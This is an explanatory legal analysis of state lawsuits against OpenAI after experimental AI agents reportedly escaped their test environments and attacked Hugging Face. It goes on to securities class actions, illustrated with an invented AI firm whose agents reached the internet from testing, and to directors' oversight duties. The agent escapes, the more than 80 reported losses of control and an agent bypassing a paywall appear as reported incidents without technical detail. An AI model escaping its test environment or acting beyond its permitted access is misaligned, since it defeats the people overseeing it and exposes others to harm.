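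This argument is stronger on fairness than on law. A driver caught speeding still owes the fine even if everyone else was speeding too. The argument may even help Bonta, who calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because if every major lab knew that its models might behave this way, OpenAI will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the attack. The state's deception claim also depends on what OpenAI itself promised, so a rival that promised less might not face the same claim after an identical incident.

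The argument may matter more when a judge decides what to order. OpenAI could say that restricting only its tests would do little for public safety if its competitors continued as before. Bonta could reply that enforcement has to begin with one company.

California's attorney general repeated his main accusation in his newsletter on 22 November, saying that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December. Its lawyers may first ask the judge to dismiss some claims, arguing that they fail even if everything the state alleges is true. Such a request would be an early test of whether public nuisance law can cover software experiments.

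### How one state's case helps another

States can work together from the start, as the June coalition did. They divide the document review and interviews, and the company has to deal with them as a group. Small states benefit most, because few of them employ people who can judge whether an AI lab's monitoring was adequate.

A private law firm can play a similar role. The eight states that sued in October share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. Once those lawyers had written the first complaint, the next seven took much less work. If the firm takes a contingent fee, as Iowa proposed in April, a state also risks little public money by joining. The overlap reduces OpenAI's work less, because it has to defend itself in each state's courts, under that state's law and before a different judge.

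California's secrecy rules also let Bonta share what OpenAI gives him with other states' prosecutors, provided they keep it confidential. Iowa's lawyers could therefore learn more about the 80 incidents than the public knows, and use that information to decide which records to demand in their own case. The number itself has been public since 16 November, so all eight states could ask to add it to their complaints without Bonta's help. Because they share lawyers, one person could draft the change for all of them.

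A final judgment could have a larger effect, because in some states a company that has fully contested a factual question and lost can't contest it again in a later case, even against a different opponent. If a California court found that OpenAI had knowingly misled the public about its safeguards, another state might be able to rely on that finding instead of proving it again. A win for OpenAI wouldn't bind states that took no part in the California case. OpenAI therefore risks more in a first trial than the penalty in that case. A settlement usually includes no finding that other states could rely on, so OpenAI has a reason to settle early, perhaps with all the states at once.

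From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will create another way for one incident to lead to action by more than one state. Its duties for large developers are nearly identical to those in California's SB 53, so companies will probably give both states much the same safety documents. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer publishes a framework saying it monitors every test of its most dangerous models, when it monitors only half of them. If the false claim conceals a catastrophic risk, the developer could be violating both laws. Each attorney general could sue separately, and the second could use the first's complaint as a starting point.

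New York can't use its new law against anything OpenAI did in 2026, but it could still use its existing consumer protection laws, as other states have done.

### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

California and Delaware have more power over OpenAI than other states do because the company began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one misuses its assets. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so when it wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, it needed both states to accept the plan.

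They did so in October 2025, after negotiations. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that a year and a half of investigation had secured concessions from OpenAI, which agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California.

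Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also agreed not to object, on conditions that included a Foundation safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. That power might not have prevented the July attack, since the experimental agents were still in testing. But both states can ask what the committee's members knew about earlier escapes, when they knew it, and whether they tried to intervene.

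When Bonta said in November that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, he came close to accusing it of breaking its promise of a year earlier. His lawsuit doesn't rest on that promise, perhaps because the laws he chose are easier to apply. A judge can check a statement about monitoring against the company's records, but would have to decide how much safety research or delay is enough to satisfy a vague promise to "prioritize" safety.

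The 2025 commitments could become more important if the case leads to a settlement. Bonta could ask OpenAI to replace the general promise with specific ones, such as outside inspection of its test environments. Jennings could seek the same terms in Delaware without first winning a lawsuit over the attack. OpenAI would have good reason to cooperate, since it plans to sell shares to the public and would not want either state to revisit its structure.

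### Which steps answered the incident, and which answered another state?

Most of the states' actions after July responded directly to the attack or to OpenAI's disclosures about it. Evidence that one state influenced another is harder to find.

| Date in 2026 | Action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida's lawsuit | Alleged harm to ChatGPT users |
| 12 June | Coalition's subpoena | Concerns about ChatGPT users |
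| 3 August | Letter from fifteen attorneys general | The attack, as described in public reports |
| 24 August | Alabama's subpoena | The attack, with the joint letter as a first step |
| 30 September | California's subpoena | The attack and other incidents at OpenAI |
| 14 October | Eight states' lawsuits | Mainly ChatGPT, with the attack as added evidence |
| 12 November | Nonprofits' lawsuit | Incidents at several companies |
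| 16 November | California's lawsuit | The attack, later disclosures and OpenAI's answers to the state |

Alabama's subpoena has the most visible link to an earlier government action, since Marshall's office presented it as coming after the coalition letter. But Marshall had signed that letter, so his office was already involved, and the attack would have given him enough reason to send the subpoena even without the coalition. The coalition may have made him act sooner or made the effort easier to justify.

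It would be wrong to count all eight October lawsuits as consequences of the Hugging Face incident. They mention the attack and came less than three months after OpenAI disclosed it, but Iowa was already looking for lawyers to pursue the company in April, almost three months before the disclosure. The only product Iowa named then was ChatGPT. The attack gave Iowa an additional claim, and it may also have led the state to sue when it might otherwise have investigated and decided not to.

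California's case is also mostly a response to the incident. Bonta began investigating after the attack. His formal steps came after the fifteen states' letter, but the evidence he relies on came from OpenAI's publications and its answers to his own office. He is also a Democrat who had been supervising OpenAI's restructuring since before the Republican coalition existed, so he already had reason to take an interest. The other states may still have put some pressure on him, because it would have looked odd for Alabama to investigate a San Francisco company while California did not.

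## When can investors sue after a government case?

Shareholders have no right to compensation just because a state's lawsuit lowers a company's market value, even by billions. They have to show that the company misled them and that they lost money because of it. They usually bring such claims in a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many investors.

Most of these investor suits rest on Rule 10b-5, a regulation under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 that bans false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Buyers of newly issued shares can also sue over errors in the prospectus, under a law that is stricter on the issuer.

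### The six parts of a fraud claim

A Rule 10b-5 claim has six elements, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Loos v. Immersion Corp* (2014). The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, so its decisions bind the judges who would probably hear a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

An invented company, Arden, illustrates the elements. Arden develops AI agents, and its shares trade at $100. On 1 March it announces that its test environments are secure and that agents cannot reach the internet from them. But agents escaped twice in February, and Arden's head of security knows it. On 1 September a state sues Arden over the escapes, which nobody outside the company had heard about. The shares close that day at $92, down 8%.

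Investors must first identify a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Arden's March claim about the internet was false when the company made it. If the agents had first escaped in April, the claim would have been true, and investors would have to find a later false or misleading statement. The escapes are probably material if customers buy Arden's agents because they trust its security.

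Investors must also prove scienter, which in the Ninth Circuit means that the company knew the statement was false or was deliberately reckless about it. If the executive who approved the March announcement had read reports of the February escapes, investors have a good case. If the reports never left the security team, Arden may only have been careless, which is not fraud. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. That leaves the same point open, because an investor would need to prove something closer to ignoring the signs than missing them.

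The required connection to a purchase or sale is easy to show, because Arden made its claim publicly and investors were trading its shares. Reliance is harder to show directly, because few shareholders read announcements about test environments. But the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that judges may presume the price of a widely traded share reflects all public information. Anyone who bought Arden shares at the market price can therefore be presumed to have relied indirectly on the March claim. Without this presumption, each shareholder would have to prove reliance individually, and class actions would rarely be possible.

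Investors must also have suffered an economic loss. Someone who bought Arden shares in April and still held them on 1 September suffered one. Someone who bought in January did not pay a price inflated by the false claim, and someone who bought in April and sold in July got the inflated price back.

The last element, loss causation, requires that the misstatement, and not something else, caused the loss. It is often the hardest to meet after a government case.

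Investors have to set out much of this in their complaint before they see any of the company's documents. Federal law normally suspends the exchange of evidence until the judge rules on the company's request to dismiss the case. The facts in the complaint must also make fraud at least as likely as an innocent explanation. Few cases reach trial. *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026) counts three jury trials in the first half of the year, the first period with more than one since 2009. In one, jurors found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

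### How much of the fall investors can recover

Arden's shares fell by $8, but investors cannot simply claim $8 for each share. Both sides would hire economists to carry out an event study, which estimates how the shares would have moved that day without the news. They would also try to separate the effects of different pieces of news. Suppose they reach these figures:

| Part of the fall on 1 September | Amount per share |
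|---|---|
| Total fall | $8.00 |
| General fall in AI shares that day | $2.00 |
| Weak sales figures that Arden published the same morning | $1.50 |
| Fear of fines, legal bills and court orders | $2.00 |
| Discovery that the security claim was false | $2.50 |

If investors bought 200 million shares after 1 March and still held them on 1 September, the total fall in the share price cost them $1.6 billion. Only $500 million of that loss was due to the discovery that Arden's claim was false.

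Both sides would agree that the losses caused by the market's fall and the sales figures must be subtracted. They would disagree about the $2 for fines and legal trouble. Arden would say that the state's decision to sue caused this loss, not anything Arden told investors. The investors could reasonably reply that if Arden had admitted the escapes in March, the share price would already have reflected the risk of a state lawsuit, and they would have paid less. Accepting that argument would raise the total to $900 million.

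The economists must also show that the fall was unusual. Arden's shares fell 6% after adjusting for the market's 2% fall. If the share price typically moves about 2% a day for no clear reason, 6% is far outside the normal range, but if it typically moves 4%, the fall could easily be chance, and a court might reject the estimate. Young AI companies tend to have volatile shares, so this could be a serious obstacle for their investors.

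A quick recovery would also reduce the damages. Federal law limits them to the difference between what investors paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth came out. If Arden's shares averaged $99 over that period, someone who paid $100 could recover no more than $1 per share.

An 8% fall would make Arden a fairly unattractive target. The median fall at the end of the period covered by a suit was 23% in the first half of 2026, the highest in 14 years, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which the consultancy compiles with Stanford Law School's database of such suits.

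### Why news of an investigation may not be enough

Investors usually prove loss causation by pointing to a corrective disclosure, which is news that reveals the truth behind an earlier misleading statement and moves the share price. If on 1 September the state had only served Arden with a subpoena, and the shares had fallen by the same 8%, investors would have learned that officials had questions, but not that Arden's security claim was false.

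The Ninth Circuit faced this problem in *Loos*. Immersion, a company that makes touch-feedback technology, announced in July 2009 that it was investigating some of its past revenue figures. Its shares fell 23% that day. The following February it admitted that it had recorded some sales too early and corrected its accounts, but the investors still lost their case.

The investors lost because they had linked their losses only to the announcement of the investigation. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that when a company announces an investigation, nobody in the market can know what investigators will find. A fall in the share price therefore reflects "market speculation about whether fraud has occurred", and investors cannot base a claim on that. The judges borrowed this reasoning from an appeals court in another region, in a case about an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),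 so it applies to government inquiries too.

This rule is a problem for investors because share prices often fall on the first hint of trouble. By the time the company confirms it, traders may have already assumed the worst, and the price hardly moves. Under a strict reading of *Loos*, investors couldn't rely on the large early fall to support their claim, and the later corrective disclosure would have caused no loss.

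The Ninth Circuit addressed this in *Jacksonville Police & Fire Pf v. Cvb Financial Corp* (2016), usually called *Lloyd v. CVB*. CVB, a California bank, had told investors that it knew of no serious doubts about certain borrowers' ability to repay. According to the investors, its largest borrower had already warned it of a possible bankruptcy. In August 2010 CVB disclosed an SEC subpoena about its lending, and its shares fell 22% the next day, from $10.30 to $8.00. A month later it wrote off $34 million of loans to that borrower, and the shares slipped only from $7.05 to $6.99.

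The investors could continue with their case. Analysts had connected the subpoena to the troubled borrower as soon as they heard of it, and the write-off later confirmed their fears. The second fall in the share price was small, which suggested that investors had already accounted for much of the problem in August. The Ninth Circuit added that under any other rule, a company could escape liability by announcing the investigation first and admitting the problem only after the price had settled.

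This argument can succeed even if the government loses its case or never sues. The SEC never opened formal proceedings against CVB, and the confirmation came from the bank's own write-off. The ruling only let the investors proceed, and they would still have had to prove the causal link later.

In Arden's case, a subpoena alone would probably not be enough. If Arden admitted in October that its agents had escaped, investors could try to recover their September losses, provided traders had understood the subpoena to be about Arden's security claims. They would have more trouble if the subpoena was vague or Arden's later admission concerned a different problem.

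### When a state's complaint reveals the truth

A complaint usually tells the market more than a subpoena, but what it adds is still only accusations.

The Ninth Circuit has declined to rule out treating accusations as corrective disclosures. In *Houston Municipal Employees Pension System v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2020), a bank's shares had fallen sharply after a former internal auditor sued it, alleging wrongdoing. The court allowed investors to rely on those allegations if the market had treated them as "sufficiently credible to be acted upon as truth" (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2020). One of the three judges, Kenneth Lee, disagreed on this point and wanted outside confirmation of the auditor's claims.

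A state attorney general is not an insider, so it is unclear how easily this reasoning extends to a state's complaint. The argument would be strongest for facts that the state got from the company. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control, for example, came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had been publicly traded, an investor could have argued that the complaint revealed an admission that the company had kept from the market.

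Much of California's complaint would be less useful to investors because it repeats what OpenAI had already published. If the stock price is presumed to reflect public information, repeating published facts cannot correct it. Investors who use this presumption to show reliance cannot easily argue that the price did not reflect a public blog post until a state quoted it.

### Warnings, slogans and silence

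Companies rarely make statements as plainly false as Arden's. More often, they warn that something might happen when it already has.

*In re Alphabet*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2021, concerned a software flaw that had exposed users' private data on Google's social network, Google+. Managers learned of the flaw in early 2018, and an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true.

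The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that someone could misuse its users' data, although it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. Facebook argued that the misuse hadn't yet harmed its business when it gave the warning. The judges still found the warning potentially misleading, because a reader would think no misuse had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Some courts elsewhere in the country have been more forgiving of such warnings.

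An AI developer that writes "our agents could escape from a test environment" is therefore taking a risk if several already have, but it can protect itself by disclosing those escapes. CVB's investors also complained about a "could" warning on falling property prices, and lost on that point because the bank had published its actual loan losses alongside the warning.

Companies face much less legal risk from vague boasts than from specific factual claims. The court dismissed the claims about CVB's "strong credit culture" because investors don't rely on such statements. A developer that says it takes safety seriously has similar protection, but "No agent can reach the internet during testing" is a factual claim that someone can check. Arden's other claim, that its environments are "secure", falls in between, and a judge would look at the context. Adding "we believe" would help, unless Arden's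 executives didn't believe the claim or knew of facts that undermined it.

This gives developers a reason to keep their safety statements vague, although SB 53 requires detailed frameworks. Federal law gives promises about the future some extra protection if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but this doesn't cover promises in the documents for an initial public offering.

Saying nothing carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company does not violate this part of Rule 10b-5 merely by failing to disclose something, even if SEC rules required the disclosure. Investors have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. If Arden had said nothing about its test environments, the February escapes alone would probably not have supported a claim. Once it described those environments as isolated from the internet,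 it had to disclose the escapes as well.

### How investors use the state's evidence

A detailed government complaint helps investors' lawyers, who must describe the fraud before they can demand documents. If a state's complaint quotes an email in which Arden's head of security warns the chief executive about the February escapes, investors can use it to argue scienter. Some judges disregard passages copied from a government complaint unless the lawyers have checked the claims themselves, while others accept them.

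Investors gain more if the state wins at trial. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had already persuaded a court that a company's statement to shareholders was false. The Supreme Court held that a shareholder who had taken no part in that case could use the finding against the company without proving it again. Judges can refuse to allow this if it would be unfair, for example because the company had little reason to fight the earlier case. A developer facing a possible penalty of $12,500 might have little reason to fight, but OpenAI could not make that argument about California's suit.

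A federal judge must give a California judgment the same effect that California's own courts would, and those courts allow people who weren't parties to the first case to rely on its findings. But the judgment would help investors only with questions that the first court had to decide. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court could find that Arden's security claim was likely to mislead the public without deciding scienter or loss causation, which investors would still have to prove.

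Investors can't always wait for such a judgment. They must bring a Rule 10b-5 claim within two years of discovering the fraud and within five years of the violation, but a state's case may take more than two years to reach trial. Investors usually file early and add what they learn from the state's case as it develops.

### Stricter liability for a prospectus

Investors can sue more easily when a company sells new shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for any material error in its registration statement, of which the prospectus is the main part. Buyers don't have to prove scienter, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. But its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they checked the statement with reasonable care.

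Under Section 11, the buyers also don't have to prove loss causation, meaning that the error caused the share price to fall. The company can still reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall. Arden would therefore have to show how much of the fall came from fear of fines rather than the discovery of the false claim. Leaving something out is riskier too, because Section 11 covers the omission of material facts that the rules required the company to include.

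Buyers face two important limits. They have to show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes hard once employees and early investors start selling theirs on the same exchange. They also can't recover more than the offering price minus the value of the shares when they sue, or minus the sale price if they sold earlier. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, and some buyers paid $114.99 on the first day of trading. If the shares were worth $70 when those buyers sued, they could recover at most $13 a share, although they had lost about $45.

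Before it listed, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 30 September in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Investors who knew of that warning when they bought shares seven weeks later could hardly claim they had thought the law was settled.

A general warning gives less protection against a claim about particular incidents. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November attribute two such incidents to Anthropic's models. If Anthropic knew of serious incidents and its prospectus described them only as possibilities, investors could use the reasoning from *Alphabet* without proving scienter. They would still have to show that the incidents were material, which is doubtful for something as minor as bypassing a paywall.

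SEC rules require a prospectus to describe important pending lawsuits, including any that the company knows a government is planning. The duty is less clear for investigations, but several courts have held that an investigation alone does not trigger it. A company may therefore be able to leave out a subpoena if the omission doesn't make the rest of the prospectus misleading. If OpenAI goes public, describing its state investigations fully might lower its share price, but leaving one out could give every buyer in the offering a claim.

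### Why private companies are harder to sue

Rule 10b-5 also covers shares in private companies, so OpenAI's investors can already sue if it lied to them. But the shares have no public market, so investors cannot use the presumption that a market price reflects public information. Each would have to show what OpenAI told them and that they relied on it. That evidence could differ between a fund that spent months examining the company and an employee who bought a few shares, so a judge would be reluctant to treat them as one class.

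A large private investor may not need a class action to sue. In 2016 the hedge fund Partner Fund Management sued Theranos, a private blood-testing company, over what it had been told before investing almost $100 million, and Theranos settled the following year. OpenAI's largest backers could bring similar claims, but they might prefer to negotiate privately because a public dispute could reduce the value of their stakes before a listing.

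Shareholders of a listed company with a large interest in OpenAI could also sue that company if it misled them about its exposure to OpenAI. Microsoft has already faced an investor suit that partly concerns its partnership with OpenAI. A state's case against OpenAI could give these shareholders new facts, but they would still have to find a false statement by the company they are suing.

### SpaceX's ban on class actions

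SpaceX had a public market price when Virginia and Oregon sued it on 23 November 2026, but its shareholders face a different obstacle. According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, the company's listing terms prohibit investor class actions and send disputes to arbitration or the Texas Business Court. In arbitration, private decision-makers hear the case instead of a judge and jury, usually in private.

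Arbitration probably matters more for fraud claims, because federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over claims under the Securities Exchange Act, so the Texas Business Court, a state court, can't hear them.

SpaceX could list on these terms because the SEC had changed its policy. For decades, the agency's staff had discouraged companies from going public with mandatory arbitration clauses, and the investment firm Carlyle dropped one in 2012 after the SEC objected. On 17 September 2025, the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer affect whether it let an offering go ahead. It did not endorse the clauses or say that state law allowed them.

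Lawyers told Law360 that shareholders would certainly challenge SpaceX's terms in court. Federal securities law prohibits agreements that waive investors' rights, but the Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that a promise to arbitrate is not such a waiver. The investors in those cases had signed contracts with their brokers, whereas someone who buys SpaceX shares through an index fund has signed nothing with SpaceX. The company can answer that shareholders accept its governing documents when they buy. Courts have enforced clauses in such documents that require shareholders to sue in a particular court, but it is uncertain whether they will treat a clause that keeps shareholders out of court altogether the same way.

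If courts uphold the terms, they will matter most to small investors. At the $2.50 per share in the table, a person with 100 Arden shares would have a claim for $250, and no lawyer would arbitrate a single claim that small. A pension fund with two million shares would have a claim for $5 million and might well go ahead. The terms could still turn out badly for SpaceX, because the lawyers who spoke to Law360 also thought it might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. It would have to pay its own lawyers in each one, and a win against one investor might not bind the next.

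Other developers may not be able to copy SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware changed its corporate law in 2025 to ensure that shareholders can bring claims of this kind in at least one court in the state. Lawyers generally read that change as ruling out mandatory arbitration.

SpaceX's terms don't bind governments either. The SEC can still sue over a misleading prospectus, and a state can enforce its own securities law.

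### How many AI suits have followed a government case?

Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research. Seven concerned AI development, two concerned companies' use of AI, and six concerned data centers, hardware or both. All 15 included claims under Section 10(b), the statutory basis for Rule 10b-5, and one also included a Section 11 claim.

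These suits made up only 13% of the main category of filings, which excludes merger disputes. But they accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion that the sued companies lost in market value when the alleged truth emerged. That figure measures the whole fall in value, without the deductions in Arden's table, so it is a poor guide to what investors will recover. Cornerstone Research also found no new suits about cybersecurity in that half-year, for the first time since 2016. Security failures like the one at Hugging Face were therefore not a major source of investor suits just before that incident.

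Cornerstone Research sorts the AI suits by the defendant's kind of AI business, so its count doesn't show how many followed a government investigation or lawsuit. The plaintiffs' law firm Pomerantz estimated in *Investigations As Loss Causations* that nearly 10% of the securities class actions filed in 2013 followed one. At that rate, one or two of the 15 AI suits would have done so, but the share may have changed a good deal since 2013.

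The 2026 investor suit against Microsoft is a typical dispute over what a company told investors about its business, and it does not depend on a state's case. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, the shareholder alleges that Microsoft's leaders promoted its AI products and its OpenAI partnership while the company was falling behind other developers. The shareholder also accuses Microsoft of breaking copyright law to train its models.

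A suit against the chipmaker Nvidia is closer to the government-related kind. On 9 November a shareholder sued Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after news of an FBI investigation involving someone Huang knew. *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit* (Chan, 2026) reports that the shares fell by 4.3% that day, cutting the company's value by about $190 billion. The shareholder's lawyers filed before trading opened the next morning, which shows that investors don't always wait for the government to finish. The suit covers people who bought shares up to 8 November, when Nvidia said it was looking into the reports. Under *Loos*, that announcement alone would not be enough, so the investors will need to point to facts that came out with it or later.

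Nvidia supplies chips to frontier developers but isn't usually counted as one, and the investigation was federal. Neither this suit nor the one against Microsoft followed a state's case against a frontier developer. OpenAI, the main target of the states' AI cases, has no listed shares. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the November cases as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. Before November, investors therefore had little opportunity to sue after a state's case against a frontier developer.

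### SpaceX as the nearest test

The Virginia and Oregon suits concern sexual images that SpaceX's Grok chatbot made of people without their consent. News of the suits was out by 7:57 a.m. in New York on Monday, 23 November, about an hour and a half before the stock market opened. Traders could therefore react as soon as it opened, which would normally be ideal for an event study.

Share prices rose unusually sharply that Monday. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose by 4.73%, the Nasdaq Composite by 6.51% and technology shares within the S&P 500 by 9.03%. SpaceX could have gained 5% and still have done worse than most of its peers. The estimated gap would depend heavily on the comparison, because using technology shares instead of the whole S&P 500 changes it by more than four percentage points, half the size of Arden's entire fall.

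The next day, a Tuesday, was also hard to interpret. Choe (2026) reports in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that AI shares fell and pulled the market down even though much of the rest of it rose. A fall in SpaceX that day could be a delayed response to the states or part of the wider fall in AI shares.

On the Friday before the suits, SpaceX's shares fell 5% in the morning and dropped below their offering price of $135. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk*, connects the fall to lenders' doubts about Musk's plan to put AI chips into orbit. Any investor who blames Grok for a loss will have to separate that loss from any caused by those doubts.

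SpaceX's shares have moved sharply without any action by a state. In October they rose by 7.79% one day and fell by 9.14% the next, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). With swings like these, an economist would struggle to rule out chance as the cause of an 8% fall, which would be dramatic for an ordinary large company. Anthropic's shares may pose the same problem. They rose by 15.9% on 30 November, when its chief executive announced that it was delaying work on its next model to improve security, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Other AI shares also rose that day, so the jump doesn't show how much investors care about security.

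Official inquiries may affect SpaceX's share price. The shares fell by 4% on the morning of 13 October, and Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Drops 4% on Agreement to Testify*, links the fall to the company's agreement to give evidence in a New York City inquiry into AI safety. But this is a journalist's explanation of one morning's trading. The inquiry revealed no false statement, so under *Loos* investors could not have recovered the loss even if the explanation was right.

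Shareholders who want to sue over the November cases will also need to find a misleading statement. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses the companies behind Grok of telling consumers "time and again" that they were protected from abuse, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). Some of those statements may date from before SpaceX listed its shares in June. California had also announced an investigation of Grok in January, so investors who bought in June would struggle to argue that they had no warning of legal trouble.

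Investors might do better with a new allegation from the states. The Record (2026), in *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*, reports the central accusation that executives deliberately allowed these images in order to win more users. If SpaceX had told investors that the images resulted from technical failures it was trying to fix, proof of a deliberate choice could be a corrective disclosure. Buyers in the June offering could also sue under Section 11, which can cover their loss from the share price's fall below $135. SpaceX would try to prove that its financing caused the fall.

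By early December the state suits were less than two weeks old, and investors still had most of the two years they have to bring fraud claims. Some may go straight to arbitration, and the public might never hear of their claims. The number of class actions against SpaceX is therefore a poor measure of how many shareholders believe it misled them.

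## Can directors be held responsible, and does insurance pay?

A state's case can also cost a company money directly, apart from any effect on its share price. Suppose a court orders Arden, the invented AI company, to pay the state $20 million over the February escapes, and Arden spends another $40 million on lawyers. If its directors knew about the escapes and did nothing, Arden may have a claim against them for the $60 million. But the directors decide whether Arden sues, and they are unlikely to want to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue them in the company's name.

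| | Securities class action | Derivative suit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Investors who overpaid for shares | A shareholder, on the company's behalf |
| Usual defendants | The company and some executives | Directors and officers |
| Loss | The overpayment | Harm to the company, such as fines and legal bills |
| Who receives the money | The investors | The company |

If a suit recovered all $60 million and Arden had one billion shares, a person with 100 shares would be $6 better off. Few individuals would sue for that. These suits are usually driven by a public pension fund with a large holding, or by lawyers who can collect a fee if the suit benefits the company.

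That benefit need not be cash. Alphabet's shareholders accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust cases by the Justice Department and state attorneys general, according to Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the suit ended in October 2025 with compliance reforms worth $500 million. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the judge noted that Alphabet had promised to spend $500 million in total, not $500 million extra, and asked about the spending it had already projected. The shareholders' lawyers received $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

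A derivative plaintiff must have owned shares when the alleged wrongdoing happened. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026 therefore can't sue this way over anything its board neglected before then, but an early investor or employee with shares could.

The plaintiff must also ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless, and many suits end at this stage. In Delaware, a plaintiff who has not asked must give specific reasons why at least half the directors could not decide impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

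### The duty of oversight

Delaware law governs the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their duty to watch for wrongdoing comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark was a health care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state rules, and the government had investigated it for four years. The judge approved a settlement that brought Caremark new procedures but no money. The lasting principle from his opinion is that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn whether their company obeys the law.

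Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or by consciously ignoring the problems reported to them. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for it.

In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had seen warning signs, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule about which reports had to reach the directors. Blue Bell sold only ice cream and could not survive unless customers trusted its product to be safe. The court held that a board that made no effort to monitor such a central risk could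 be acting in bad faith, and it let the suit go ahead.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) shows how much detail a complaint needs. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Using Boeing's own records, the shareholders showed that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety until April 2019. The audit committee discussed the first crash for a few minutes at a time, as a matter of supplies, factory disruption and legal trouble. The chief executive waited about a week after that crash to write to the board, then assured the directors that the fleet was safe, and none of them pressed him.

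Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", but this did not persuade the judge. After the second crash, one director had proposed in an email that the board devote an entire meeting to quality, and the judge took this as a sign that the directors had known what they should have been doing. The case eventually settled for $237.5 million, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra.

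The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers owe the same duty within their own areas. The officer in that case ran human resources while sexual harassment spread, and had allegedly harassed employees himself. An AI developer's head of security could face a similar claim for hiding from the board that agents had escaped. But the board decides whether to sue unless shareholders can show that it isn't impartial. Boeing's shareholders failed to show this for their claim against the officers, so the judge dismissed that claim but let the one against the directors continue.

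### When a state's letter is a red flag

A red flag is evidence of misconduct that a director or officer can't properly ignore. In the McDonald's case, waves of worker complaints to a federal agency helped show that the head of human resources knew about the harassment. An attorney general's letter can show knowledge more directly, because it has a date, an addressee and a description of the problem. After fifteen states wrote to OpenAI in August, any director who saw the letter would struggle to claim they didn't know about the Hugging Face attack.

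Shareholders already use state enforcement cases to argue that directors failed in their duties. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes a pension fund's September suit over Google's privacy record. The fund cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general over location tracking and the "Incognito" browsing mode, and argues that the board ignored such warnings. The suit concerns privacy rather than AI, but an OpenAI shareholder could make the same argument using the states' cases against OpenAI.

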